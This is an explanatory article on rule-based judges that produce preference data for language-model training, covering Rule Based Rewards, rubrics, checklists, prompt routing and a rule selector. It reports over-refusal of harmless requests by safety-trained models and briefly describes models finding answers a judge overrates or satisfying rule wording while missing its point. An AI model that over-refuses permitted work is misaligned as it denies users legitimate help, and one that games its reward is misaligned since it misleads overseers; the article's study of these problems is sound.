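# Rule-based judges that produce preference data in place of human labellers

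## What a rule-based judge does

Chatbots such as ChatGPT get much of their manner from a late stage of training in which a language model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. At first, paid human labellers chose the preferred answer. A rule-based judge is a system that makes this choice instead, by checking both answers against written rules and recording which one meets them better. A language model usually does part of the checking.

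Take a user who asks a chatbot for a malware program in C++. The developer wants the chatbot to turn such requests down without insulting anyone. Answer A reads "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Answer B reads "I can't help with that. That request is reprehensible." (The request and the phrases come from Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, who built a rule-based system at OpenAI.)

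A human labeller reads both answers and follows a page of instructions. The instructions might give 7 points to a refusal with a short apology, take off a point for each bad trait, and give 1 point to any answer that contains the malware. A gets a 7, B gets less, and the labeller marks A as preferred. The labeller's choice is recorded, but the reason for it is not. That matters when labellers fill gaps in the instructions with their own habits. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some labellers who ranked answers to messages about self-harm favoured the ones that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

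A rule-based judge splits the same decision into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about one answer:

| Proposition | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| The answer states an inability to comply | yes | yes |
| The answer criticises the user or the request | no | yes |
| The answer provides at least part of what the user asked for | no | no |

A rule then ranks the combinations. For requests that call for a firm refusal, a refusal without criticism ranks highest, a refusal with criticism ranks lower, and anything that supplies the malware ranks lowest. Response A is in the top tier and B is in the middle one, so the judge marks A as preferred, as the labeller did. Unlike the labeller, the judge leaves a table, so someone who disagrees with the label can look for the wrong cell or rule.

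### How a model learns from pairs

The usual next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained one for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs for training, and ranking nine gives 36.

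Nobody tells the reward model what number an answer deserves. It has to find numbers that fit the pairs, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that A is the preferred one is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the first answer is preferred. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

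Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded winner. The penalty is 0.31 when the winner is ahead by one point and 1.31 when it is behind by one point, and training pushes the scores nearly three times as strongly in the second case. This stronger correction helps when the label is right, but it also makes a wrong label more damaging on an easy pair than on a close one, because the reward model already has the easy pair in the right order and the label pushes the scores strongly toward the wrong order.

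Once the reward model is ready, it is used to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely while penalizing large departures from the starting model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that a language model can serve as its own reward model, and showed how to train it without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model. Putting that score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a penalty that depends only on the language model. Each training step then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest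 push on pairs the model scores in the wrong order.

Both methods need a prompt, two answers and a verdict, and they work the same way whoever gives the verdict. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, could therefore replace human verdicts on harmlessness with a language model's and keep the rest of the pipeline as it was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the human comparison probability with a machine's. This raises the questions of how closely the machine's verdicts match human judgement and how their biases affect the model that learns from them.

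### Which parts are rule-based

Most rule-based judges rely on a language model's judgement, for example to decide whether "That request is reprehensible" criticises the user. The model or program that decides is called the grader, and it checks one proposition about one answer at a time. Ordinary code can settle some propositions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives the example of whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, a kind of question that language models handle badly.

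Fixed rules then turn the grader's answers into a verdict. They determine which propositions matter for a given prompt, how much weight each one gets, and which combinations rank above others. The same answers always produce the same verdict. A bad label can therefore come from either a misreading by the grader or a badly written rule, and each needs a different fix.

Some systems that use written criteria leave out this fixed part. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey, distinguishes explicit aggregation, where a formula combines the verdicts on each criterion, from implicit aggregation, where a language model receives the whole list, weighs the criteria internally, and returns one final score.

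The simplest alternative is to ask a language model which answer is better. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) showed a model a text and two candidate answers, then measured the probabilities it assigned to replying "1" or "2". The order of the answers affected the result, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A similar method is to give each answer a single overall grade. For the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a language model gave each of four answers one mark from 1 to 10 covering usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The answers with the highest and lowest marks became the pair. A single mark doesn't show how much correctness the model traded for creativity.

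*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* tests fairly directly whether splitting the judgement into checklist items helps. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions, then graded two answers to each instruction item by item, with code helping on the items that allowed it. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the pairs by direct preference optimization. In the comparison run, the same judge used nearly the same prompt but gave one overall score without a checklist.

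On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the small model's score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 with the checklist labels and fell to 76.1 with labels based on the same judge's overall scores. On IFEval, which tests mostly formatting instructions, its score rose from 77.3 to 78.6 with the checklist labels and fell to 75.2 with the overall ones. Only the checklist labels included code checks, so the gains can't all be attributed to the breakdown into items. With ArmoRM, an existing reward model, the small model scored 83.5 on InFoBench, close to the checklist result, but fell to 76.0 on IFEval.

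### Labelling pairs and direct reward

The same rules can be used in training in two ways. In pair labelling, the judge compares finished answers before training starts, and its verdicts form a dataset for training a reward model or for direct preference optimization. In direct reward, the judge scores each answer the language model writes during reinforcement learning, and that score is the reward.

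*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes one judge used both to label preference pairs and to provide reward directly. For pair labelling, the model in training wrote eight answers to each instruction, and the judge scored each answer twice on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair if those averages differed by more than 0.05. For direct reward, the judge scored every new answer during training against a list of criteria fixed in advance for that prompt.

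Lee and colleagues compared direct reward with training a reward model on labelled pairs. They tested both on summarisation, using a small model that gave overall judgements without detailed rules. Human evaluators preferred the model trained by direct reward 60% of the time. One likely cause is that the reward model learns from answers the language model wrote early on, and the language model's answers look less and less like those as training continues. Mu and colleagues chose direct reward for a related reason, which is that rules lose detail when they are used to train a reward model.

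A result found when a rule-based judge labels preference pairs may not hold when its scores are used directly as rewards, and vice versa. A pair records only the order of two answers, so a judge whose scores are badly spaced can still label every pair correctly, but under direct reward the spacing affects training. A judge that labels pairs can also discard close calls, while one that supplies rewards must score every answer. Under direct reward, the language model can try thousands of answers against the judge and may find some that the judge overrates. A finished set of pairs passes on only the mistakes already in it, although a reward model trained on those pairs can have weaknesses of its own.

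A success rate from this literature means little unless the reader knows whether it came from direct reward or from pair labelling. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns direct reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an influential example, treats the reward for a checkable answer, such as the solution to a sum, as a list with only one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys many similar studies in fields including creative writing, research planning and medical consultation. There are fewer studies of pair labelling. Along with the checklist experiment, they include *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which applies the idea to models that handle images, and *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), which starts from 481 candidate pairs and trains the same model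 on a rule-based labeller's verdicts and on a model judge's.

### How the method developed

In early 2022 the standard method was that of InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues), in which about 40 contractors ranked answers by overall quality and their rankings trained one reward model. That September, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced 23 written rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, such as "Do not offer financial advice". People still checked whether Sparrow followed them. Each participant received one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then reported whether it had. Three months later Bai and colleagues used a language model to compare answers. For each pair, the model chose the less harmful answer under one of 16 general principles, drawn at random. It labelled 182,831 pairs this way,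 while people continued to label for helpfulness. In 2023 Lee and colleagues tested machine labels against human ones and found that evaluators liked the resulting summaries equally well. Machine judges still lacked detailed rules, since a principle like "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to work out what harm is. In 2024 Rule Based Rewards supplied narrow propositions and fixed rankings, and used them to compute the reward directly. From 2025 the field turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring an answer, often written for one prompt and usually by a language model. The checklist project of 2025 had a separate list for each of its 130,000 instructions, whereas Sparrow had the same 23 rules for every conversation.

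### The job in order

1. People write the rules, or have a language model draft them, and break them into propositions that a grader can check.
2. The judge classifies each prompt to find the rules that apply, a step called scenario routing. Had the user asked how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program, answers A and B would both be over-refusals, harmless requests declined because they resemble harmful ones. A's good manners would not help it.
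3. The grader checks each proposition on each answer. Its makers measure and tune it on a gold set, a small collection of examples that people have labelled with care.
4. Aggregation combines the grader's verdicts into one order or one number.
5. Hard vetoes override the total. An answer that breaks one of these rules goes below every compliant answer, however good it is otherwise.
6. The judge turns the ordered answers into preference pairs, drops those that are too close, and abstains where no rule covers the case.
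7. People audit the labels and the rules behind them.
8. They revise the rules when the trained model starts to satisfy the wording and miss the point.

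## Writing rules that a machine can check

A grader can't apply a policy such as "we don't help people commit crimes" because it leaves open which requests count as asking for help, what the chatbot should write instead, and how a rude refusal compares with a polite one. Mu and colleagues published a full example of how to close these gaps, with every proposition listed. Their method takes what the people in charge have agreed the chatbot should do and turns it into a content policy, a behaviour policy, a list of propositions and a set of classes.

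### From policy to classes

The example content policy sorts prompts into nine categories across four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Criminal advice has one category for requests for instruction in wrongdoing, such as "give me a malware program in C++", and another for prompts that concern crime without asking for such instruction, such as news articles, historical summaries and requests to classify a passage. Without the second category, a request to summarise a report on a hacking trial would be grouped with requests for malware, and the chatbot would learn to refuse harmless requests.

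The behaviour policy assigns each category a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance as its response type. A hard refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement of inability. A soft refusal is a gentler answer for someone who may be in distress. The malware request should get a hard refusal, and the news summary request should get compliance.

Mu and colleagues then list 21 propositions, each with a one-line definition and a sample phrase. They require a hard refusal to contain an apology and a statement of inability, and nothing else. They mark four traits as undesired: claiming human feelings, recommending professional help, citing a policy and asking for more information. A refusal is unacceptable if it criticises, insults or threatens the user, or if the model refers to itself as "we".

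Combinations of these propositions then place each answer in one of five classes:

| Answer to the malware request | What decides it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Apology and inability, nothing added | Ideal |
| "I'm sorry, but according to our guidelines I can't help with that." | Cites a policy | Minimum acceptable style |
| "I can't help with that. That request is reprehensible." | Criticises the request | Unacceptable |
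| "Let's talk about pizza instead!" | Doesn't follow from the conversation | Illogical |
| Working malware code | Contains disallowed content | Disallowed |

The order runs mostly from best to worst, but Mu and colleagues gave unacceptable and illogical answers the same value when they tried setting weights by hand.

The response type determines whether a proposition counts for or against an answer. Recommending professional help, for example, is undesired in a hard refusal and required in a soft one. Soft refusals also rank higher when they contain no links or named resources, a rule that addresses some human labellers' preference for answers with a US hotline number. Keeping the propositions separate from their values makes the rules easy to change. A developer who no longer wants apologies can edit one entry and run the judge again. With human labels, the same decision can mean discarding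 data and collecting more.

### Rules that people write

The 21 propositions are rules written by hand, and they worked well for their purpose. In a human evaluation, the model trained with them avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of its answers and refused 3.0% of the harmless requests. A model trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content in all of its answers but refused 15.3% of the harmless requests. These figures come from direct reward, not from pair labelling.

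Writing rules by hand is slow. Wang and Xiong (2025) point out in *AUTORULE* that it takes subject expertise and often a new set of rules for each scenario, and that companies keep most of their rule sets private. Long lists can also need pruning. *C3AI* (2025) used statistical analysis to select the 15 most informative and robust of 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution for training, though four of those 15 still concern cultural sensitivity. A more serious weakness is that a hand-written list covers only what its writers thought of, and Mu and colleagues warn that their own example omits many kinds of harm.

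### Rules extracted from existing preferences

Preference data implicitly contains people's reasons, so several groups have tried to recover rules from it. Wang and Xiong first give a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, two answers, tell it which one was recorded as the winner, and ask it to explain why that answer won. The model then turns its own chain of reasoning into rule-like statements. Finally, it merges the statements from all the examples, which shrinks the list to 1–2% of its original size. They obtained 25 rules from 256 examples in UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from a language model.

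Individually, these rules agreed with the recorded preference in 66.6% to 85.5% of the pairs where they favoured one answer. A rule against extrapolating beyond the given context agreed most often. The rule "Balance thoroughness with brevity to prevent information overload while ensuring clarity" agreed least often, which is unsurprising because it doesn't specify where the balance lies.

Wang and Xiong then added the share of satisfied rules to an ordinary reward model's score and trained Llama-3-8B on the total. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and the win rate is corrected to remove the advantage of length. The model won 21.6% of comparisons, against 16.8% for the best model trained without the rules. However, the grader's instructions also required answers to satisfy each rule "concisely", a condition the researchers added by hand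 rather than extracting from data. Much of the gain seems to depend on that word, because without it the win rate fell to 16.5%, no better than the baseline. Removing it also raised the uncorrected win rate from 18.6% to 21.6%, which suggests that the extracted rules alone favour longer answers.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues extract a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model receives the prompt, the answers and their ranking, and writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules cover the prompt's explicit requirements, and principles cover unstated qualities. One prompt is to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". A hard rule requiring a negative form can't separate them because both are negative, but a principle about preserving the original meaning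 can.

The same model then judges the pair using the new rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the model picks the wrong winner. They used the surviving rubrics to train one model that writes criteria for new prompts and another that compares answers using those criteria. Together, the two models, with 8 billion parameters each, averaged 70.1 across ten tests of judging. The best rival of similar size scored 61.7, and the untrained base model, writing and applying its own rubrics, scored 57.7. One prompt asked for fewer than two paragraphs. Two rival judges preferred a longer answer, but the rubric-trained judge detected that it broke the limit.

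The filter tests a rubric only against the recorded label, so it discards a sound rubric that contradicts a wrong label and keeps a bad one that happens to agree with the label. Some of the labels came from reward models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reproduce biases in the data, particularly on subjective or cultural matters.

Written comments provide more information than a bare verdict. *RLBFF* (Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback), an Nvidia project by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), started from 40,821 prompts with two answers each and up to three human comments on each answer. A commenter might praise code for fixing a bug but complain that it lacks inline comments. A language model turned such remarks into principles marked yes or no, such as "includes inline comments: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers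 dropped principles without a plausible supporting quotation, along with the 13.8% that an answer only partly met. They then kept a principle only if every other commenter on that answer had made a similar point. This last filter accounted for most of the removals, and about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles remained. When three volunteers checked a sample of 126, their majority view matched the extracted principle in 88.9% of cases.

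Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no answers because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale, and would disagree even more about degrees of conciseness. Their reward model takes a principle, a prompt and an answer as input. It scored 83.6 on RM-Bench, a test of whether judges prefer substance to style, while a standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same prompts and answers scored 78.5. Some of that advantage depends on supplying a suitable principle for each kind of question, since the score fell to 81.9 when the principle was always "accuracy of information".

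The principles are weakest in their wording, because more than half are a single word, such as "clarity". Agreement between commenters shows that they all had clarity in mind, but a grader still doesn't know how unclear an answer must be to fail.

### Rules that a model writes for each prompt

A language model can also write the criteria without preference data, using the prompt alone or the prompt and a sample answer. This is the cheapest way to get criteria, and it can cover any subject. When the criteria are flawed, they typically omit something important or include something misleading.

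Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, call the omissions "dimensional blind spots". They give the example of a user who asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. A model told to write a general rubric takes the request literally and gives the most weight to whether the answer lists all the companies and describes each one's strategy and history. No criterion covers whether this is possible in one reply, and an answer that briefly covers Apple, Amazon and a few others can pass.

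Fu and colleagues have the model write five short rubrics, one each as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each role contributes three to seven yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3, and a program removes exact duplicates. With GPT-OSS-120B as both writer and grader, accuracy on RewardBench-2, where a judge must score every good answer above every bad one, rose from 64.4% to 74.5%. To check whether the longer list explained the gain, they used a much smaller model to generate the general rubric five times and pooled the results. This gave 43.9%, against 51.2% for the five roles, so the variety of viewpoints matters beyond the number of criteria.

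The NASDAQ rubric also has problems that pooling doesn't solve. It gives 3 points for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical and another 3 for acknowledging that the request is too broad, so an answer can earn 6 of the 25 available points for one remark. Fu and colleagues deliberately keep such near-duplicates because they think agreement between roles may signal importance. Their example of a passing answer explains how one might study NASDAQ companies but doesn't name any, and many users would prefer the paragraph about Apple.

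Misleading rubrics do more damage than incomplete ones. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had two small models write five rubrics for each of a set of difficult RM-Bench pairs, in which the worse answer is the more polished one. GPT-5 graded the rubrics, and the researchers selected 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one poor one. They then measured how often judges trained from the same models picked the right answer:

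| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |

A random rubric made almost no difference to the judges, and they did worse with a poor rubric than with none. The gap between good and poor rubrics comes partly from how they were graded, because GPT-5 scored each one on how well it separated the better answer from the worse one, as well as on how well it captured the prompt. Even so, bad criteria clearly led the judges to make errors they would otherwise have avoided.

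Kawabata and Sugawara trained the judge to reject misleading rubrics. For each labelled pair, they generated 16 rubrics and found the one that moved a judge furthest toward the right answer and the one that moved it furthest away. They used those two to train both the rubric writer and the judge, which learned to label rubrics helpful or misleading and ignore the misleading ones. When nine rubrics in ten were poor, the Qwen3 judge with this training was right about 70% of the time, against 52% for a judge that always used the rubric. The weaker Tulu3 judge sometimes rejected good rubrics too. The method also needs labelled preferences for training, so it still depends on earlier judgements.

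### How specific a rule should be

Rule writers have to decide how specific to be. Constitutional AI relied on broad principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. The attraction, according to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), is that people can read the values behind the training instead of guessing at them from thousands of labels. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) went further and used a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The largest models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, but more detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms.

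In 2024 OpenAI's researchers were checking refusals for a short apology. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic moved their main public documents toward broad guidance. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January. According to *Claude's new constitution*, it replaces the earlier list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it kept firm boundaries but retired much of the detailed style guidance.

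OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. The refusal rules of 2024 show how such cases can arise. They mark down any refusal that cites a policy, but if the user asks which policy the request would break, a good answer has to mention one. A grader given only the proposition will penalise that answer. A grader that is also given the rule's purpose, such as stopping the chatbot from using regulations as an excuse, might judge it correctly.

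The argument for specific rules starts from a warning by Kundu and colleagues, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) repeats, that a model interprets "good for humanity" through its training data, so it may favour the perspectives best represented there. Developers can't easily detect this before release. Two graders can also read "harm" differently, and if the record lists the same principle beside both labels, nobody can trace the disagreement. Broad values also leave many pairs undecided. Harm minimisation rules out a response containing malware, for example, but it doesn't clearly rank a polite refusal above a preachy one.

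The case for specific propositions is stronger for preference labelling. The constitution and the Model Spec guide a model that answers many kinds of requests, whereas a grader has a narrower task and should give the same verdict on the same text every time. A team can still keep the explanations in its policy, put narrow propositions under them, and return to the explanations when a proposition gives a silly result. A strong current model might label pairs just as well from the explanations alone. Kundu and colleagues' results don't settle this, because they date from 2023 and concern the behaviour of trained assistants.

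### Tests for a usable proposition

Each proposition should test one property. One of Wang and Xiong's extracted rules requires a tone that is conversational, empathetic and professional, and neither too formal nor dismissive. A judge has to give one verdict on all five properties, so neither verdict is correct for a reply that is professional but cold. Mu and colleagues avoid this problem by checking separately for an empathetic apology, judgemental language, insults and threats.

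A grader should also be able to answer the question from the prompt and reply alone. It can check whether a reply recommends a doctor, but not whether the reply "anticipates user needs", because those needs are in the user's head. It also can't confirm that sources are reliable without looking them up. One proposition on Mu and colleagues' list, "Provides a complete and accurate response to the request", is weak because it requires outside knowledge and combines two questions. Their largest grader judged it correctly 82.9% of the time, its lowest accuracy on any of the 21 propositions, compared with 98.3% for the statement of inability.

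Finally, the writer should be able to give two similar examples, one that fits the definition and one that doesn't. For judgemental language, "That request is reprehensible" fits, while "Malware can damage other people's computers" does not, because it states a harm without criticising anyone. If two colleagues disagree about the second sentence, the definition needs another clause before a grader uses it. The examples can go straight into the grader's instructions.

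Some qualities will fail these tests however carefully someone words them. Mu and colleagues give the overall coherence of an essay as an example, and suggest using a rule to forbid slang in the essay and human preference data to cover its coherence.

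## Sending each prompt to the right rules

A polite refusal is right for the malware request and wrong for the question about killing a Python process, so no single ranking of refusals can label both correctly. A weighted score doesn't work either. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, describes a score that is 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness, which may work well for safe prompts. But if working malware gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal gets the reverse, the malware scores 0.9 and the refusal 0.1. The judge therefore has to choose its rules based on the prompt, using fixed categories, combinations of prompt attributes, a trained selector, or a new rubric for every prompt.

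### Fixed categories

In the simplest design, people define a list of categories, a classifier puts each prompt into one of them, and each category has its own rules. Mu and colleagues' response types work this way. Routing takes only one classification per prompt. Most of the work comes earlier, in agreeing on the categories and building the classifier. Mu and colleagues already had a moderation model that detected unsafe requests, and they warn that a team without one may have to do extra work to get labels.

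The typical error is to send a prompt to rules that favour the opposite answer. Mu and colleagues had 5,871 training prompts sorted by response type twice, once by people and once automatically. People agreed with the automatic choice on 85% of the prompts it marked for compliance, 90% of those it marked for a hard refusal and 96% of those it marked for a soft refusal. For 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, that gives:

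| Automatic route | Prompts | People agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 486 | 413 | 73 |
| Hard refusal | 432 | 389 | 43 |
| Soft refusal | 82 | 79 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 881 | 119 |

About one prompt in eight goes to rules that people would not have chosen. People wanted the chatbot to refuse the 73 prompts in the top row, but the judge will now prefer an answer that complies. Most of the other 46 are misrouted in the opposite direction. People marked about 456 prompts per 1,000 for compliance, but only 413 of those go to the compliance rules, and the other 43 are harmless requests that go to refusal rules.

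The damage from a wrong route depends on the answers in each pair. If one answer complies and the other refuses, the wrong route reverses the label. If both refuse, both fail the compliance rules, and the judge may drop the pair as a tie. People also misread prompts, so the classifier may have been right in some of the 119 disagreements. Mu and colleagues used the automatic routes for their rule-based training and still got a safe model that rarely over-refused, so a system can work despite this much disagreement.

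An earlier project, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), used far more categories. It defined 58 scenarios, such as planning, explaining code and writing a job application, and 332 criteria for them, to build Auto-J, a judge model with 13 billion parameters. The criteria for planning include feasibility and coverage of matters like the budget, alongside general criteria such as accuracy. The project's scenario classifier was right on 72.55% of test prompts. That is worse than the agreement in Mu and colleagues' system, but most of the errors probably do less harm. If the classifier mistakes a blog post for a social media post, the general criteria for accuracy and text quality still apply.

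Li, Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-4 kept too closely to the scenario criteria when it was given them to review a single answer. So they had it write one critique with the criteria and one without, then merge the two. For comparisons, they told it to use only the criteria that clearly distinguished the two answers, plus any other factors that did.

Xu and colleagues used a mixture of judges instead of one judge with many criteria. Their system sorts prompts into five non-overlapping tasks: general chat, instruction following, maths and coding, engagement, and harmful intent. A program compares maths answers with the known result, unit tests check code, and language models check chat answers for false refusals and factual errors. Chat, instruction following, and maths and coding share one reward model for helpfulness, because the researchers saw a positive correlation among those tasks.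 Other teams could check for such a correlation before splitting a category, since two categories whose rules nearly always agree don't need a classifier to separate them.

The resulting model improved on one trained with a standard reinforcement learning method by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user questions. These are direct-reward results, and the two models also differed in their judges and training algorithm, so the gains don't show how much the routing contributed.

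Later evaluators keep this idea but use looser categories. SaMer, by Feng, Ding and colleagues, evaluates answers on several dimensions, on the premise that different scenarios need different criteria. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* combines the outputs of several judges, each with its own rubric, using a method learned from data. Because the combination is learned, a label depends less on one classification being right.

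### Combinations of prompt attributes

A prompt's topic isn't enough to decide whether to refuse it, because a question about burglary may come from a novelist, a historian or someone planning a break-in. The labeller in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* therefore records six attributes of each prompt. It sees the prompt without the answers, because seeing an answer can change how it reads the prompt. One attribute is the topic, chosen from a list of ten, and the other five are yes-or-no labels for educational framing, historical framing, fictional framing, a request for a specific method and a request for ordered steps.

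These attributes allow 10 × 2⁵ = 320 combinations, and eight rules handle them. On a sensitive topic, a prompt that asks for a method or steps calls for a refusal, even if the request is for a novel. If the prompt asks for neither and has one of the three framings, it calls for an answer. Adding an attribute is easier than redrawing a list of categories, but each new attribute doubles the number of combinations that the rule writers have to think through. Sorting the prompts takes one language model call per prompt.

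The typical error is a single wrong attribute that reverses the label. "How did safecrackers work in the 1920s?" is a historical question, so the judge should prefer an explanation to a refusal. If the language model marks it as a request for a specific method, the judge prefers the refusal. Even if the model got each attribute right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all six right for only 74% of prompts. Many of those errors would not change the label, because the rules often need only some of the attributes.

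### A trained selector

Besides the prompt's category and attributes, a selector can look at the two answers and choose the rules on which they differ. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built such a selector, called the Rule Adapter, in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*. They compare the problem to a judge deciding a cybercrime case with a handbook of every law. Applying every law would take too long, and laws chosen at random might be irrelevant, such as traffic laws.

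GPT-4 wrote 400 safety rules, drawing on published lists of harms and principles. The researchers cut these to 100 with a determinantal point process, a method that favours sets of dissimilar items. Some of the 100 are narrow, such as a rule against encouraging piracy. Others, such as "Accept the response that best builds trust", are hard to check because the grader is given one answer at a time and can't compare it with the alternatives.

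The grader, Llama3-70B, decides whether an answer follows a rule by choosing "Yes", "No" or "Irrelevant". The score is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", so it runs from −1 to 1. The method then picks the five rules on which the two answers' scores differ most, with a bonus for rules that are relevant to the prompt:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s}\ \sum_{i=1}^{100} s_i\Big(\,|\psi_i(A)-\psi_i(B)| + \gamma\,\mathrm{sim}(x,u_i)\Big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{100} s_i = 5$$

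Here ψ_i(A) is answer A's score on rule i, and s_i is 1 if the method picks that rule and 0 if it doesn't. The relevance term, sim(x, u_i), measures how close in meaning the prompt x is to u_i, the text of rule i. The constant γ sets how much relevance counts, and Li, Gao and colleagues chose a value of 2.

One example prompt asks for a handbook on social media for the armed forces. Only answer A discusses privacy and security, so the two answers' scores differ by 0.93 on the rule about promoting cybersecurity. Even if that rule had the lowest relevance of any rule for this prompt, 0.10, its total would be 0.93 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.13. A rule about authenticity online has a much higher relevance, 0.27, but both answers recommend authenticity and their scores differ by only 0.00025, so its total is 0.54 and the method leaves it out. The judge averages each answer's scores on the five chosen rules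 and prefers A.

Finding the gaps directly takes 200 checks per pair, because the grader must apply 100 rules to two answers. The Rule Adapter, a model with 3 billion parameters, predicts the five rules from the prompt and answers, which leaves only ten checks. Its training data contained 63,000 pairs, made by pairing six answers to each prompt in all 15 possible ways. That implies about 4,200 prompts, 25,200 answers and 2.5 million checks. The adapter saves 190 checks per pair, so it must be used on roughly 13,000 new pairs to save as many checks as its training data required. Li, Gao and colleagues labelled 1,000 pairs in their experiment, but they released the adapter so that others could reuse it.

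### The theorem behind the selector

Li, Gao and colleagues offer a proof that choosing the rules with the largest gaps maximises the mutual information between those rules' votes and the true preference, which is how much the votes reduce uncertainty about which answer is better. The theorem covers only the gaps, so it doesn't justify the relevance bonus the method uses in practice.

It assumes that each answer is equally likely to be the better one, which is harmless because their order is arbitrary. It also assumes that the size of a rule's gap determines how likely its vote is to be right, according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A rule with no gap would be right half the time, and one with the largest possible gap, 2, would be right 88% of the time. Most of the result follows from this second assumption, which applies regardless of what the rule is about. For example, a large gap on a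 rule about voting rights would count as strong evidence about which of two lists of pet videos is better.

The last assumption is that the rules' votes are independent once the true preference is fixed. Li, Gao and colleagues justify it by pointing out that they chose dissimilar rules for the pool, but their handbook example suggests that the votes are not independent. Four of the five rules chosen for that example concern privacy or cybersecurity, and all four seem to reward the same point in answer A, so the average counts that point four times.

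The proof also wrongly adds up the information from the separate votes, which partly repeat each other because they track the same truth. Five rules with the largest possible gap would carry 0.47 bits each, which adds up to 2.4 bits about a question whose answer contains only one bit. The conclusion still holds under the stated assumptions, because a less reliable vote is equivalent to a more reliable one with noise added, so replacing it with the more reliable vote can't lose information.

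### How well the selector works

To test the labels, Li, Gao and colleagues used the 1,000 pairs to fine-tune Skywork-8B, an existing reward model. They repeated the training with labels from other methods and measured each model on the safety part of RewardBench, which has 740 pairs with a known better answer:

| Source of the training labels | Overall safety score | Questions to refuse | Safe prompts to answer |
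|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 92.7 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 | 92.8 | 75.7 | 96.4 |
| The same five random rules for every pair | 92.9 | 77.2 | 96.0 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 93.3 | 79.9 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4's own preference, without rules | 93.4 | 79.4 | 96.0 |
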